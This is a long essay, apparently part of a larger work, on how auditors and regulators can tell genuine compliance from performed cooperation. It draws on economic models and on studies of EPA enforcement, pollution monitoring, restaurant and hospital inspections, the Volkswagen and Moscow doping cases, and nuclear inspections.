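Regulators commonly inspect a party less when it has a good record. Studies of this practice usually start from Harrington (1988), *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, which addressed a puzzle in American pollution control. Firms comply much of the time even though, according to *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and a violator it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying.

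In Harrington's explanation, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects one group rarely and treats it leniently, and inspects the other often and fines it more heavily. Firms move between the groups according to what inspectors find.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Complying costs a plant $10,000 a quarter. A plant in the trusted group has a 10% chance of being inspected each quarter, and the only punishment for a violation is a move to the watched group. In the watched group, the chance is 50%, the fine for a violation is $15,000, and one clean inspection returns the plant to the trusted group.

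A plant's cheapest plan is to comply while watched and violate while trusted. Complying while watched costs $10,000 a quarter, more than the expected fine of $7,500, but a clean inspection returns the plant to the trusted group, where polluting costs almost nothing. Under this plan, it spends an average of two quarters in the watched group and then ten in the trusted group, at a cost of about $1,700 a quarter, compared with $7,500 for always violating and $10,000 for always complying.

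This explains Harrington's puzzle, because the prospect of fewer inspections leads a plant to comply some of the time when the fine alone would not. But the share of clean inspections in the plant's file is a poor guide to how often it complies. The plant complies in only one quarter out of six, yet half of its inspections are clean, because every move into the watched group follows a failed inspection and every move out follows a clean one. If the regulator then halves the inspection rate for trusted plants to 5%, the plant will comply in only one quarter out of eleven and pollute the river more, but half of its inspections will still be clean.

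An inspector can partly correct for this by keeping the two groups' results separate. Clean inspections in the watched group show how a plant behaves when it has a strong incentive to pass. A regulator should be most reluctant to eliminate the few inspections in the trusted group, because they show how the plant behaves when it is under less pressure.

Real plants may have stronger reasons to keep their trusted status. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019) analysed the EPA's enforcement of air pollution law using over 2.5 million quarterly observations of plants. The EPA labels the worst offenders "high priority violators", and inspections and fines increase sharply as a plant's status worsens. In one version of the paper's model, the label alone is as bad for a plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it damages relations with the neighbours. The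 researchers also simulated a system with the same total fines but no escalation for repeat offenders. It had more than 22 times as many high priority violators and 267% more pollution damage.

These results strongly support treating parties according to their record, at least as a way of getting them to clean up. However, they are simulations from an estimated model and concern escalating fines rather than inspection holidays, so they don't show how much trusted plants pollute. One of the paper's examples also suggests that investment in equipment is a better reason to relax scrutiny than a run of good behaviour, because it is much harder to undo an investment than to stop being helpful. A Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after a leak. The EPA returned it to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after the refinery had made two investments in pollution abatement, including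 new emissions monitors.

Other researchers doubt that firms follow Harrington's logic closely. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two such groups and found that their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. A simple model of people with limited ability to calculate fitted the results better. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, argues that the original results rely heavily on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different solution to the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. Firms have an incentive to relax on holiday under all of these accounts,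 but the size of that incentive depends on which is right.

### What silence means

A party can also leave a question unanswered. How suspicious this should make the auditor depends on what the party could have shown. A party can withhold some kinds of evidence but would find them very hard to fake. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey by Sobel, gives the example of a doctor who doesn't have to hang up all of her diplomas, but whose patients can reasonably assume that the ones on the wall are real.

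The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that under such conditions staying silent can be as damaging as confessing. Suppose ten plants discharge 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 tonnes a year. Each has a sealed meter reading that it can show or withhold but not alter. If all of them withheld their readings, the inspectors would assume the average, 55 tonnes, so the five plants with 50 tonnes or less would do better to show theirs. The remaining plants average 80 tonnes, so those with 60 and 70 would show theirs too. The last three average 90, so the plant with 80 would disclose, and then the plant with 90 would do the same to avoid being mistaken for the worst. Only the plant with 100 tonnes has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the inspectors can treat silence as a reading of 100 tonnes.

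In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed how this reasoning fails if the party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are 100 plants, ten at each level of discharge, and half of the plants at each level have a broken meter. The inspectors can't tell a plant with a broken meter from one that is hiding a bad reading. In equilibrium, plants with readings of 60 tonnes or less disclose them, while the 20 plants with higher readings stay silent, as do the 50 with broken meters. The silent plants discharge about 64 tonnes on average, so a plant with a reading of 70 is better off hiding it.

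If the permit limit is 60 tonnes, 40% of all plants are in violation, compared with 57% of the silent ones (40 out of 70). Silence is still evidence of a violation, but it is far from proof, and most of the silent plants have no reading to hide.

A trade secret has a similar effect. Some honest parties will stay silent if disclosure would harm them for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the auditor has to allow for them. This was the difficulty with Iraq's missing records, because Iraq might have withheld them or they might not have existed.

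Judging by the models, an auditor should settle what records a party must keep long before asking to see them. If the rule requires a working meter, and inspectors check that it works, a plant can't later claim to have no reading, so its silence becomes much more informative. The auditor must also be willing to assume the worst about a party that won't answer, since otherwise the party has no reason to speak.

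Regulators often reduce the penalty for a party that reports its own violation, so such a report can be self-interested even though it seems to go further than any of these models require. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* analyses schemes that offer violators a certain sanction in place of an uncertain one. If the fine for a spill is $100,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, a plant that keeps quiet can expect to pay $20,000 on average. If the regulator charges $19,000 to those who come forward, a plant that cares only about money will report the spill. The report is accurate and saves the inspectors work, but it gives them no evidence about whether the plant will spill again.

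### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula needs a starting estimate, and auditors rarely have a good one because nobody can count the parties that fake cooperation without being caught. The choice of estimate greatly affects the answer. The table below repeats the earlier example with three different starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | After five independent smooth visits | After five smooth visits that stand or fall together | After one surprise check passed |
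|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 70% | 54% | 82% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% | 98% |

Two auditors could agree about everything that happened at the plant and still reach estimates of 33% and 98%. They would at least agree that the surprise check was stronger evidence than the five visits. If they write down their numbers, they can also see that they disagree about the plant's past, not the evidence.

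The likelihoods are guesses too. An auditor who estimates how often performers pass from the records of parties that inspectors eventually caught will get too low a figure, because those parties were the clumsier ones. The auditor will then treat each smooth visit as stronger evidence of real compliance than it is.

The arithmetic also covers only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The 82% estimate after the surprise check assumed that the plant didn't know the inspectors were coming. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone tipped it off, and that a performer with a warning passes as often as a complier, with probability 0.9. Performers then pass 41% of the time instead of 20%, and the estimate falls to 69%. The auditor couldn't tell from the visit whether the plant had been warned. An auditor who is very sure after a few good results should probably try to think of a third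 explanation.

The analysis so far also assumes that the party never switches between complying and performing. Real parties change, as Valerie Braithwaite's postures do, so old evidence becomes less informative. If a plant has a 10% chance each year of switching from complying to performing or back, an estimate of 70% that it is complying falls to 66% after a year without new evidence, and keeps drifting towards 50%. The reputation models are also too unforgiving. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, a single lapse proves that the candidate is disloyal, but honest plants sometimes fail inspections. A plant that is only performing can therefore cheat occasionally and call it an accident.

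The hardest problem is that a plant can learn which checks inspectors find persuasive and prepare for those checks. If performers used to pass the surprise check 20% of the time and have learned to pass it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and the probability that a passing plant is really complying falls from 82% to 60%. Inspectors will see more plants pass, as they would if the plants were getting cleaner. They can slow the test's decline by choosing among several tests at random and by checking some plants in ways they never disclose. To find out how much the test has weakened, they need evidence the plant didn't help produce, such as measurements of the river.

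## Cooperation checked against independent measurements

Researchers have compared how factories, counties, kitchens and hospitals look to their auditors with independent evidence such as satellite readings, death records and the results of surprise visits. This evidence serves the same purpose as measuring the river in the chemical plant example. Some of these studies found that the cooperative parties really did behave better, while others found that conduct was better while somebody was checking.

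### Companies that reported their own violations

The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations. A company that finds one through its own checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another can have its penalty reduced or waived. It must also run regular internal audits. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

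EPA staff disagreed about what these reports meant. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) mentions one inspector who said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, and another who said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. The doubters had some grounds, since over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and some economists wondered whether companies were disclosing them to distract inspectors from worse problems.

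Toffel and Short tested whether the facilities that disclosed violations behaved better afterward. They matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had disclosed nothing and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed a violation.

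They measured conduct by the number of "one-time releases", toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. Internal audits should prevent some of these, because staff who check the tanks will find the weak ones. Facilities in the sample had averaged 1.7 such releases a year. After disclosing, facilities had about 0.35 fewer a year than the comparison group, a fall of 20%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the fall probably wasn't an earlier improvement continuing.

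Matching can't rule out a hidden common cause, such as a new manager who both reported the old violation and replaced the old tanks. This would matter a lot to someone deciding whether the Audit Policy works, but much less to an auditor, who only wants to know whether a company that reports itself is likely to behave better afterwards, whatever the cause.

The improvement was clearest among facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before. Their one-time releases fell by 23% relative to similar facilities that hadn't disclosed. Among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, the fall was 7%, which could easily have been chance. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. If past records made no difference, a gap this large would appear about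 6% of the time, so the results don't establish that self-reporting is meaningful only when it comes from a company with a good record.

Toffel and Short (2011) report in the abstract of the journal version that firms that disclosed violations improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. The abstract doesn't mention past records, so the overall improvement seems a safer basis for an auditor's judgement than the split by past record.

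The larger weakness is that facilities report their own release figures to the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant that secretly dumped waste would presumably leave it out of the register too. Better internal audits ought to uncover more accidents to report, which would work against the result, but a facility that expected fewer inspections might report less carefully. Because the register is separate from the Audit Policy, a facility would have to mislead the EPA in two places, but the register is still much less independent than a river sample.

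Even so, the result is more encouraging than most research on voluntary environmental programmes, which has found little or no improvement among participants. Toffel and Short suggest this is because most programmes cost almost nothing to join, so a polluter can join as easily as anyone else. Under the Audit Policy, a company has to pay for internal audits and tell the regulator that it broke the law, which is closer to a costly signal in Spence's terms.

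Companies don't always carry out their promises to police themselves. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short and Toffel studied this in a 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, with data on hundreds of industrial facilities between 1993 and 2003. Compliance improved when regulators closely watched companies that had promised to audit themselves, and worsened when regulators made overt threats. Companies that started policing themselves only after the EPA said it would punish them did not improve.

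Short's explanation is that a threat turns self-regulation into a game of cat and mouse. This fits Valerie Braithwaite and Reinhart's finding that some taxpayers respond to threats with defiance. But regulators are likely to threaten companies they already distrust, so part of the difference may come from the companies rather than the threats. Either way, an auditor should probably give a promise less credit if it followed a threat, and should keep watching whether or not there was a threat.

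### Air that was cleaner on monitoring days

The Clean Air Act makes American counties themselves audited parties. If a county's monitors record too much particulate pollution (fine dust and soot), its factories face stricter permits and its government can lose federal money for roads. Many monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory, which is expensive. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. The agency therefore allows many sites to measure only every sixth day, and it publishes the schedule in advance.

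Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to check pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. The satellite estimates particulate matter in the air from how it scatters and absorbs sunlight, and it passes over whether or not a monitor is running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

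Something else could in principle follow a six-day cycle, though it is hard to think what. Zou ran several checks:

- Around sites that measured every day, and so gave nobody a reason to time anything, he found no gap.
- More than 800 sites measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but no legal standard applied to their readings. He found no gap there either.
- The EPA network retired 490 of the six-day sites during the period. The gap around them had been about 2.1%, and it closed once they stopped measuring.

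The retired sites also showed where the gap came from. After a site closed, pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. So polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than shifting them to unmonitored ones, and people living nearby had breathed cleaner air one day in six.

The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It was over 7% when a county's particulate level in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard, and undetectable when recent air had been well within the standard. Parties behaved differently when the result mattered to them, and Sobel's model predicts a similar pattern for lies. An auditor who sampled only when recent air had been well within the standard would have found nothing wrong.

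Local governments know last month's readings for the whole county, which factories usually don't. Zou therefore looked at "Action Day" warnings, which local authorities issue when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and use less energy. Using 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, he found that authorities were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. This accounts for only about 100 of the warnings, and each of them may have done some good. But concern for residents' health doesn't easily explain the timing, since bad air is just as harmful on unmonitored days.

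Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These plants typically run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily move production around. Coal power plants, which often run around the clock, would find this much harder. An auditor can therefore judge a good result partly by how easily the party could have produced it for one day.

The satellite also has limits. It passes at about 10:30 in the morning, measures the whole column of air rather than the air at street level, and can't identify who emitted the pollution. Zou's evidence that local governments helped coordinate the cuts is suggestive, and he presents it that way.

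Throughout this period, a county could run its monitors on every required day and hand over accurate readings, which is full cooperation by most standards. Its declaration would be correct but would still make the air look cleaner to the EPA than it was.

More frequent measurement seemed to reduce the gap. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap averaged under 0.3% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a gap at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

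### Inspections that staff could see coming

In Maricopa County, Arizona, health inspectors normally visit kitchens without warning. In May 2020, to protect vulnerable people from COVID-19, the county switched hospitals, nursing homes and similar places to inspections by video call. The inspector had to book a time, and the person in charge of the kitchen did the checks on camera with a thermometer and test strips. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits.

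A video inspection needs far more help from kitchen staff than an ordinary one. In an award application, the county called the manager's "active, hands-on role" an unexpected bonus because managers were learning from it. Inspectors were also finding fewer violations, so an auditor who relied on the files would have seen cooperation and compliance improve together.

Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, used inspections from 2018 to 2022 to compare 619 kitchens that switched to video inspections with 13,660 that didn't. An inspector can easily miss a dirty corner on video, so he first looked at five violations that staff had to test for in either kind of inspection, such as food that isn't cold enough. Inspectors found about 27 of these per 100 inspections of the affected kitchens before the switch, and 53% fewer on video. When surprise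 visits resumed, the rate returned to its old level.

Nearly all of the improvement was there on the first call, and it disappeared when the inspectors turned up unannounced. If the managers had been learning, it should have grown with each call and lasted afterwards. The simplest explanation is that staff checked the refrigerator the day before.

The video calls may also have made everyday conduct worse. Compared with before the calls began, inspectors found 39% fewer violations overall on video, but 25% more on the first surprise visit afterwards. This suggests that kitchen staff had relaxed once they knew when the next inspection would be. By the second surprise visit, a count weighted by severity was close to its old level again.

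The pandemic complicates this, because it hit hospitals and nursing homes harder than ordinary restaurants. Makofske checked the surprise visits that the affected kitchens received in the pandemic's first weeks and found no unusual change in the five tested violations. A later staff shortage could still explain part of the 25%, but it is less likely to explain why conduct recovered so soon after surprise visits returned.

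In Maricopa, the person in charge of a kitchen also decides, before each inspection begins, whether the county will publish the resulting grade. The affected kitchens had agreed to publication about 80% of the time, and this rose by 6.6% for the video inspections, when they could be confident of the result. On the first surprise visit afterward, the kitchens that declined to publish a grade had a severity-weighted violation count about 43% above the old level, while those that agreed showed no significant change.

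How well openness indicated conduct therefore depended on whether the manager knew a visit was coming. On a surprise visit, she has to agree or refuse while the kitchen is in its ordinary state, so her decision is some evidence of that state. If the visit is booked, she has had time to fix the problems that would have made her refuse.

Partial warning can have a similar effect. In an earlier study of Las Vegas buildings that housed several food businesses, Makofske found that inspectors recorded more violations at a business when they inspected it first than when they had already visited its neighbours. Staff at the businesses inspected later probably knew that inspectors were in the building.

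Surprise inspections don't fully solve the problem, because a party can still change its conduct after the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends its surveyors unannounced. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The sample included about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks, and the two groups of patients were similar.

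Of the patients admitted in a survey week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. The confidence interval for the overall gap runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, and the fall in mortality was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

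The researchers found no significant change in the infections and safety problems they examined. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, they thought that clinicians might be more vigilant under intense observation. A doctor can pay closer attention for a week without intending to deceive anyone. If clinicians were only being more vigilant, a difference between watched and unwatched conduct is not enough to show strategic performance. The difference does mean that the auditor sees better conduct than usual, and the surveyors could not have known how much better.

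### What happened when inspectors came less often

Harrington's model shows that an inspection holiday can give a party with a good record a reason to relax. The two research groups that studied self-reporting and video inspections also have some evidence on whether this happens.

The EPA never promised companies a break from inspections under the Audit Policy, and its official position was that a company's own audits didn't replace them. But Toffel and Short found that facilities received 17% fewer inspections after disclosing a violation than the comparison group did. The reduction was 23% for facilities with clean records, while those with a recent violation or enforcement action showed no sign of a reduction. Regulators seem to have judged each disclosure in light of what they already knew about the facility.

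The facilities with clean records were also the ones whose accidental releases clearly fell, so there is no sign here that they took advantage of the lighter scrutiny. But they still received more than three-quarters of their usual inspections, so the reduction in scrutiny was small. Accidental releases also harm the company as well as the environment, so they may not be the first thing to get worse when inspections are reduced. A better test would use a violation that saves the company money.

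In Maricopa the loss of scrutiny was much greater, and a lapse in hygiene could save staff time. Kitchens got worse on average, but the change varied with their records from 2018, before scrutiny fell. Those with no violations that year showed no significant deterioration after the video period. Among kitchens in the higher-risk categories that had had at least one seriously bad inspection, the severity-weighted violation count rose by about 46%.

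He suggests moving some inspections from lower-risk kitchens with two clean visits in a row to higher-risk kitchens with severe violations. This seems sensible, although the groups are fairly small, so a finding of "no significant deterioration" could miss a modest one. The clean records that predicted good conduct also came from surprise visits, and clean records from booked video calls would have been a much poorer guide because nearly every kitchen looked better on the calls.

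Both studies therefore give some support to reducing inspections of a party that has a good record under checks it couldn't prepare for, but not to reducing them merely because the party has become more helpful. The facilities with poor records also reported their own violations, and the evidence that they improved is weak.

### Two offers of cooperation that failed a second check

Zou compares the gap between monitored and unmonitored days to the cheating at Volkswagen, whose diesel cars also ran cleaner when their emissions were being measured. Volkswagen had offered what looked like a remedy before regulators discovered why the cars' emissions differed.

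In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two Volkswagen diesels emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the same models passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. That December it began a voluntary recall of nearly 500,000 cars in the United States to update their software. A regulator might reasonably have concluded that Volkswagen accepted there was a problem and was paying to fix it.

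In 2015 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, tested cars repaired under the recall. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the recall had brought only a limited benefit, so California's engineers varied their tests to find out why. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results, and the regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper one. Volkswagen then admitted that its software detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them.

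The recall was a misleading sign of good faith. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, employees had used a 2014 software update to make the cars better at telling a test from ordinary driving. They had told regulators that the update was meant to improve emissions.

The Moscow anti-doping laboratory case concerns records rather than conduct. In September 2018, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) lifted its suspension of Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's data by the end of the year. The data would help show which athletes had doped during years of state-supported cheating. WADA's experts copied it in January 2019, a few weeks late, which appeared to be a breakthrough after Russia had refused access for years.

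WADA already had a copy of the laboratory's database, which a whistleblower had supplied in 2017. When investigators compared it with the copy handed over later, they found that hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the later copy. Somebody had also deleted or altered files in the weeks before the handover, and had planted messages that appeared to incriminate the laboratory's former director. Russian officials offered technical explanations for the differences, which WADA's experts didn't accept. WADA imposed four years of sanctions in December 2019. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that the data had been manipulated, but halved the sanctions to two years.

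Whoever altered the Moscow data did so even though WADA had announced in 2017 that it had the whistleblower's file. They either didn't expect a careful comparison or thought the truth would be more damaging than getting caught. A party that is only performing cooperation may therefore hide even what the auditor already knows, so an auditor shouldn't assume it will be honest about something merely because lying would be foolish.

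In both cases the second check worked because the party didn't control it. California could choose how to drive the cars, and WADA had a copy that nobody in Moscow could edit. They would have learned very little from more of the same cooperation, such as another recall or a faster handover. But the two cases are well known because the parties failed, and nobody writes much about genuine recalls or handovers, so we can't infer from these cases how often such cooperation is genuine.

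### From an average to one party

An auditor usually has one party to judge, while most of these studies measure averages over hundreds or thousands. The averages are useful for estimating whether a kind of cooperation tends to go with better conduct, and how much conduct tends to worsen when nobody is monitoring it, but they don't show which parties are complying.

The 20% fall in accidental releases could mean that every facility that reported itself cut its releases by a fifth, or that one in five stopped having accidents altogether while the rest carried on as before. In the first case, an auditor can trust all of them a little more. In the second, a few of the self-reports are strong evidence of improvement and the rest are no evidence at all, but the average doesn't show which are which.

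Even in the simpler case, an auditor would take a long time to recognise an improved facility from its own results. Suppose accidents happen at random, with an average of 1.35 accidental releases a year at an improved facility and 1.7 at one that hasn't improved. A year with no releases is then about 1.4 times as likely at the improved facility. An auditor who started with a 50% probability that the facility had improved would move to 59% after such a year, and to only 53% after a year with one release. Real accidents are more erratic, so the true figures would be lower.

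The studies also don't give the likelihood ratio for a self-report. Toffel and Short compared companies that self-reported with companies that didn't, but nobody had identified which companies in either group were really complying and which were only appearing to.

Zou's estimates for individual counties show how hard it is to draw conclusions about one county from the average. In some counties, the air appeared dirtier on monitoring days, which makes no sense as a strategy. He thinks pollution blowing in from neighbouring counties explains much of this. To reduce the noise, he combined each county's figures with those for the region within 150 miles. This is a reasonable way to find clusters of suspicious counties, but it would be unfair to accuse a county partly because of what its neighbours did.

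A related project comes closer to judging individual parties. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for local governments that skip monitoring when they expect bad air. They compared the dates on which a monitor shut down with the dates of the local government's own pollution alerts. If a monitor keeps failing on just the days with alerts, chance is a poor explanation. They tried the method first on a monitor in Jersey City and then on more than 1,300 across the country, and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked suspicious.

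If all 1,300 monitors were run honestly and each had a 5% chance of failing the test, about 65 would fail by chance. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honestly run monitors but miss more dishonestly run ones, the same trade-off as in the IAEA's tests. The 14 areas are therefore a good list of places to investigate, for instance by putting a second monitor next to the one that keeps breaking down.

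## Why openness can bring more adverse findings

If the EPA put a second monitor next to one that keeps breaking down, the county's recorded pollution would probably rise even though its air had not changed. Any increase in openness, meaning how much an auditor can see, can have this effect. An auditor who only counts adverse findings may therefore conclude that a party's conduct is getting worse when it is improving.

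The expected number of findings is

expected findings = number of violations × chance of detecting each one.

Suppose the chemical plant commits 20 violations a year and inspectors detect 10% of them, an average of two findings a year. The managers then hand over the night-shift logs and let inspectors walk around without an escort, which raises the detection rate to 60%. They also cut violations to eight a year. The inspectors can now expect 4.8 findings a year, more than twice as many as before, even though violations have fallen by 60%. Chance matters with numbers this small, but if inspectors detect each violation independently, they will find more violations in a year after the changes than in a year before them about 88% of the time.

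Findings rise whenever detection grows by a larger factor than violations shrink. Detection at the plant is six times better, so the managers would have to cut violations to three or fewer to expect fewer findings. Findings can also fall because the plant hides its violations better. If it still commits 20 violations but detection drops to 5%, the inspectors will expect one finding instead of two. For the same reason, an AI developer that starts publishing its own incidents can look worse than a secretive competitor.

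An auditor who knew the detection rate could estimate the number of violations by dividing the number of findings by that rate, but auditors usually have to guess the rate. Five findings suggest about eight violations if inspectors detect 60% of them, and 25 if they detect 20%. One way to estimate the rate is to send two teams that don't compare notes. Suppose the first team finds six violations, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second team found three of the first team's six, so it probably detects about half of all violations, and its five findings suggest a total of about ten. This estimate will be too low if the plant has hidden some violations so well that neither team could have found them.

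### Old violations come out first

New access also uncovers violations that have accumulated over the years. Suppose the plant has 30 old violations, such as buried drums that leak, and inspectors have been finding about three a year. With the new access, they find 60% of the existing violations each year. The plant fixes everything they find and commits only two new violations a year. Inspectors will then find about 19, 9, 5, 3 and 2 violations over the next five years, so the count will not drop below its old level until the fifth year.

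If the plant were still committing ten new violations a year, its annual findings would be about 24, 16, 12, 11 and 10. The two plants are easy to tell apart by the fifth year but not in the first, when an auditor might have to decide whether openness is working. Dating the violations makes this much easier, because only about one of the cleaner plant's 19 first-year findings would be new, compared with six of the other plant's 24.

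### When China automated its air monitors

Chinese cities used to have some control over the pollution readings they sent to the central government, which judged local officials partly by those readings. The government then automated the monitors, which made the readings much harder to alter. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used cities' different automation dates to make 654 comparisons of reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed up.

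The air wouldn't become a third dirtier on the day a new monitor was connected, and bad weather is an unlikely explanation because the connection dates varied so much. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and in 33 of them it was too large to attribute to chance. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those where the air had actually been dirtier. Perhaps not all of the 35% was manipulation, since a new instrument may read higher than an old one for technical reasons and poorer cities may have had worse equipment to begin with, but it would be hard to explain most of the increase that way.

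A city that cut its real pollution by 20% in the year it automated would still have reported about 8% more (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08). A ranking of cities by progress that year would have put it behind a city that did nothing and kept its old monitors. The sensible response is to start a new series on the day of automation and compare later readings only with each other.

The earlier figures had also misled the public. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents hadn't known how much protection they needed.

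### The dispute over human rights reports

The Chinese researchers knew which day the readings became more accurate, but scrutiny often increases gradually, so nobody can date the change. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether such gradual increases have distorted the standard measures of how governments treat their citizens.

Two of these measures are the Political Terror Scale and the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) data set. For both, coders read annual reports from bodies such as the US State Department and Amnesty International, then score each country on abuses such as torture and political killing. The scores show little improvement worldwide since the early 1980s. But the reports have become longer and more detailed over time, as more local groups collect evidence and more victims can reach those groups.

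In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, Clark and Sikkink found that better information affected both the reports and the two sets of scores. They compared Latin American countries' scores with evidence that truth commissions gathered later, and they advise extra caution when using the scores to judge whether a country has changed. David Richards, who helped create CIRI, replied in 2016 that the supposed information effects in its data were a myth.

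In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss made the bolder argument that the people writing and coding the reports had become stricter, so a government could behave better than its predecessor and get the same score. Edelman worried about the opposite, that judges' standards slide towards what employers already do. Fariss's statistical model treats a government's real conduct as hidden and every measure of it as imperfect. It combines the scores with separate records of massacres and other mass killings, which researchers have often revised as new evidence emerged. The model lets the strictness of the annual reports change over time but assumes that the strictness of the killing records stays constant. On that assumption, respect for human rights has improved.

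David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement depends on the assumption. Fariss defended his result the next year in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*.

The difficulty is the same as at the chemical plant. If reports of torture stay at 100 a year, torture has halved if the chance of detection doubled, but hasn't changed if the chance of detection stayed the same. Researchers can't tell which happened from the reports alone, so they need a record of something with a stable detection rate. Mass killings are a reasonable choice, because it is hard to hide a massacre for thirty years. But they are a less convincing guide to torture, since a government can stop massacring villagers and still beat suspects in police cells.

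An auditor can avoid some of this trouble by keeping a small part of every audit the same. If inspectors request the same ten records each year and judge them by the same written standard, they can compare those results over time even as the rest of the audit expands.

### Six states that let inspectors see more

Arms inspections produce fewer and larger findings, so counting them is of little use, and the auditor has to consider the nature of each one. In Iraq, inspectors uncovered most of the secret nuclear programme only after 1991, when they had far wider access. Six other states also became more open and then faced findings that looked bad.

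North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992, ahead of the deadline, and officials invited Hans Blix, then head of the agency, to see any site he liked. The declaration said North Korea had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when plutonium was separated. The samples inspectors took at the plant pointed to several operations over about three years. The United States had also shown the agency satellite pictures of two places that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency formally asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

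South Africa's October 1991 declaration covered its highly enriched uranium but didn't mention that much of it had come out of bombs. When the agency checked the figures against the enrichment plant's old operating records, the plant seemed to have produced more than South Africa had declared. The government let inspectors see more records and take more measurements, and the gap shrank until ordinary measurement error could account for it. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Suspicion abroad was growing by then, and officials had already destroyed the weapon designs, but after the announcement inspectors could visit the former weapons sites and study the dismantling records.

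South Africa's secret was much more serious than North Korea's. South Africa had concealed a finished arsenal, while the finding against North Korea began as a discrepancy over small amounts of plutonium. The main difference between the two states was how they behaved when inspectors wanted to know more.

South Korea and Iran are also worth comparing. In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10% and a maximum of 77%. Other scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The disclosure was not entirely spontaneous, because the IAEA had already found traces of the plutonium. Before the protocol took effect, the agency had also asked to visit the laser laboratory,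 and the government had refused. The protocol then required South Korea to declare much more of its research, so the experiments would probably have come out anyway.

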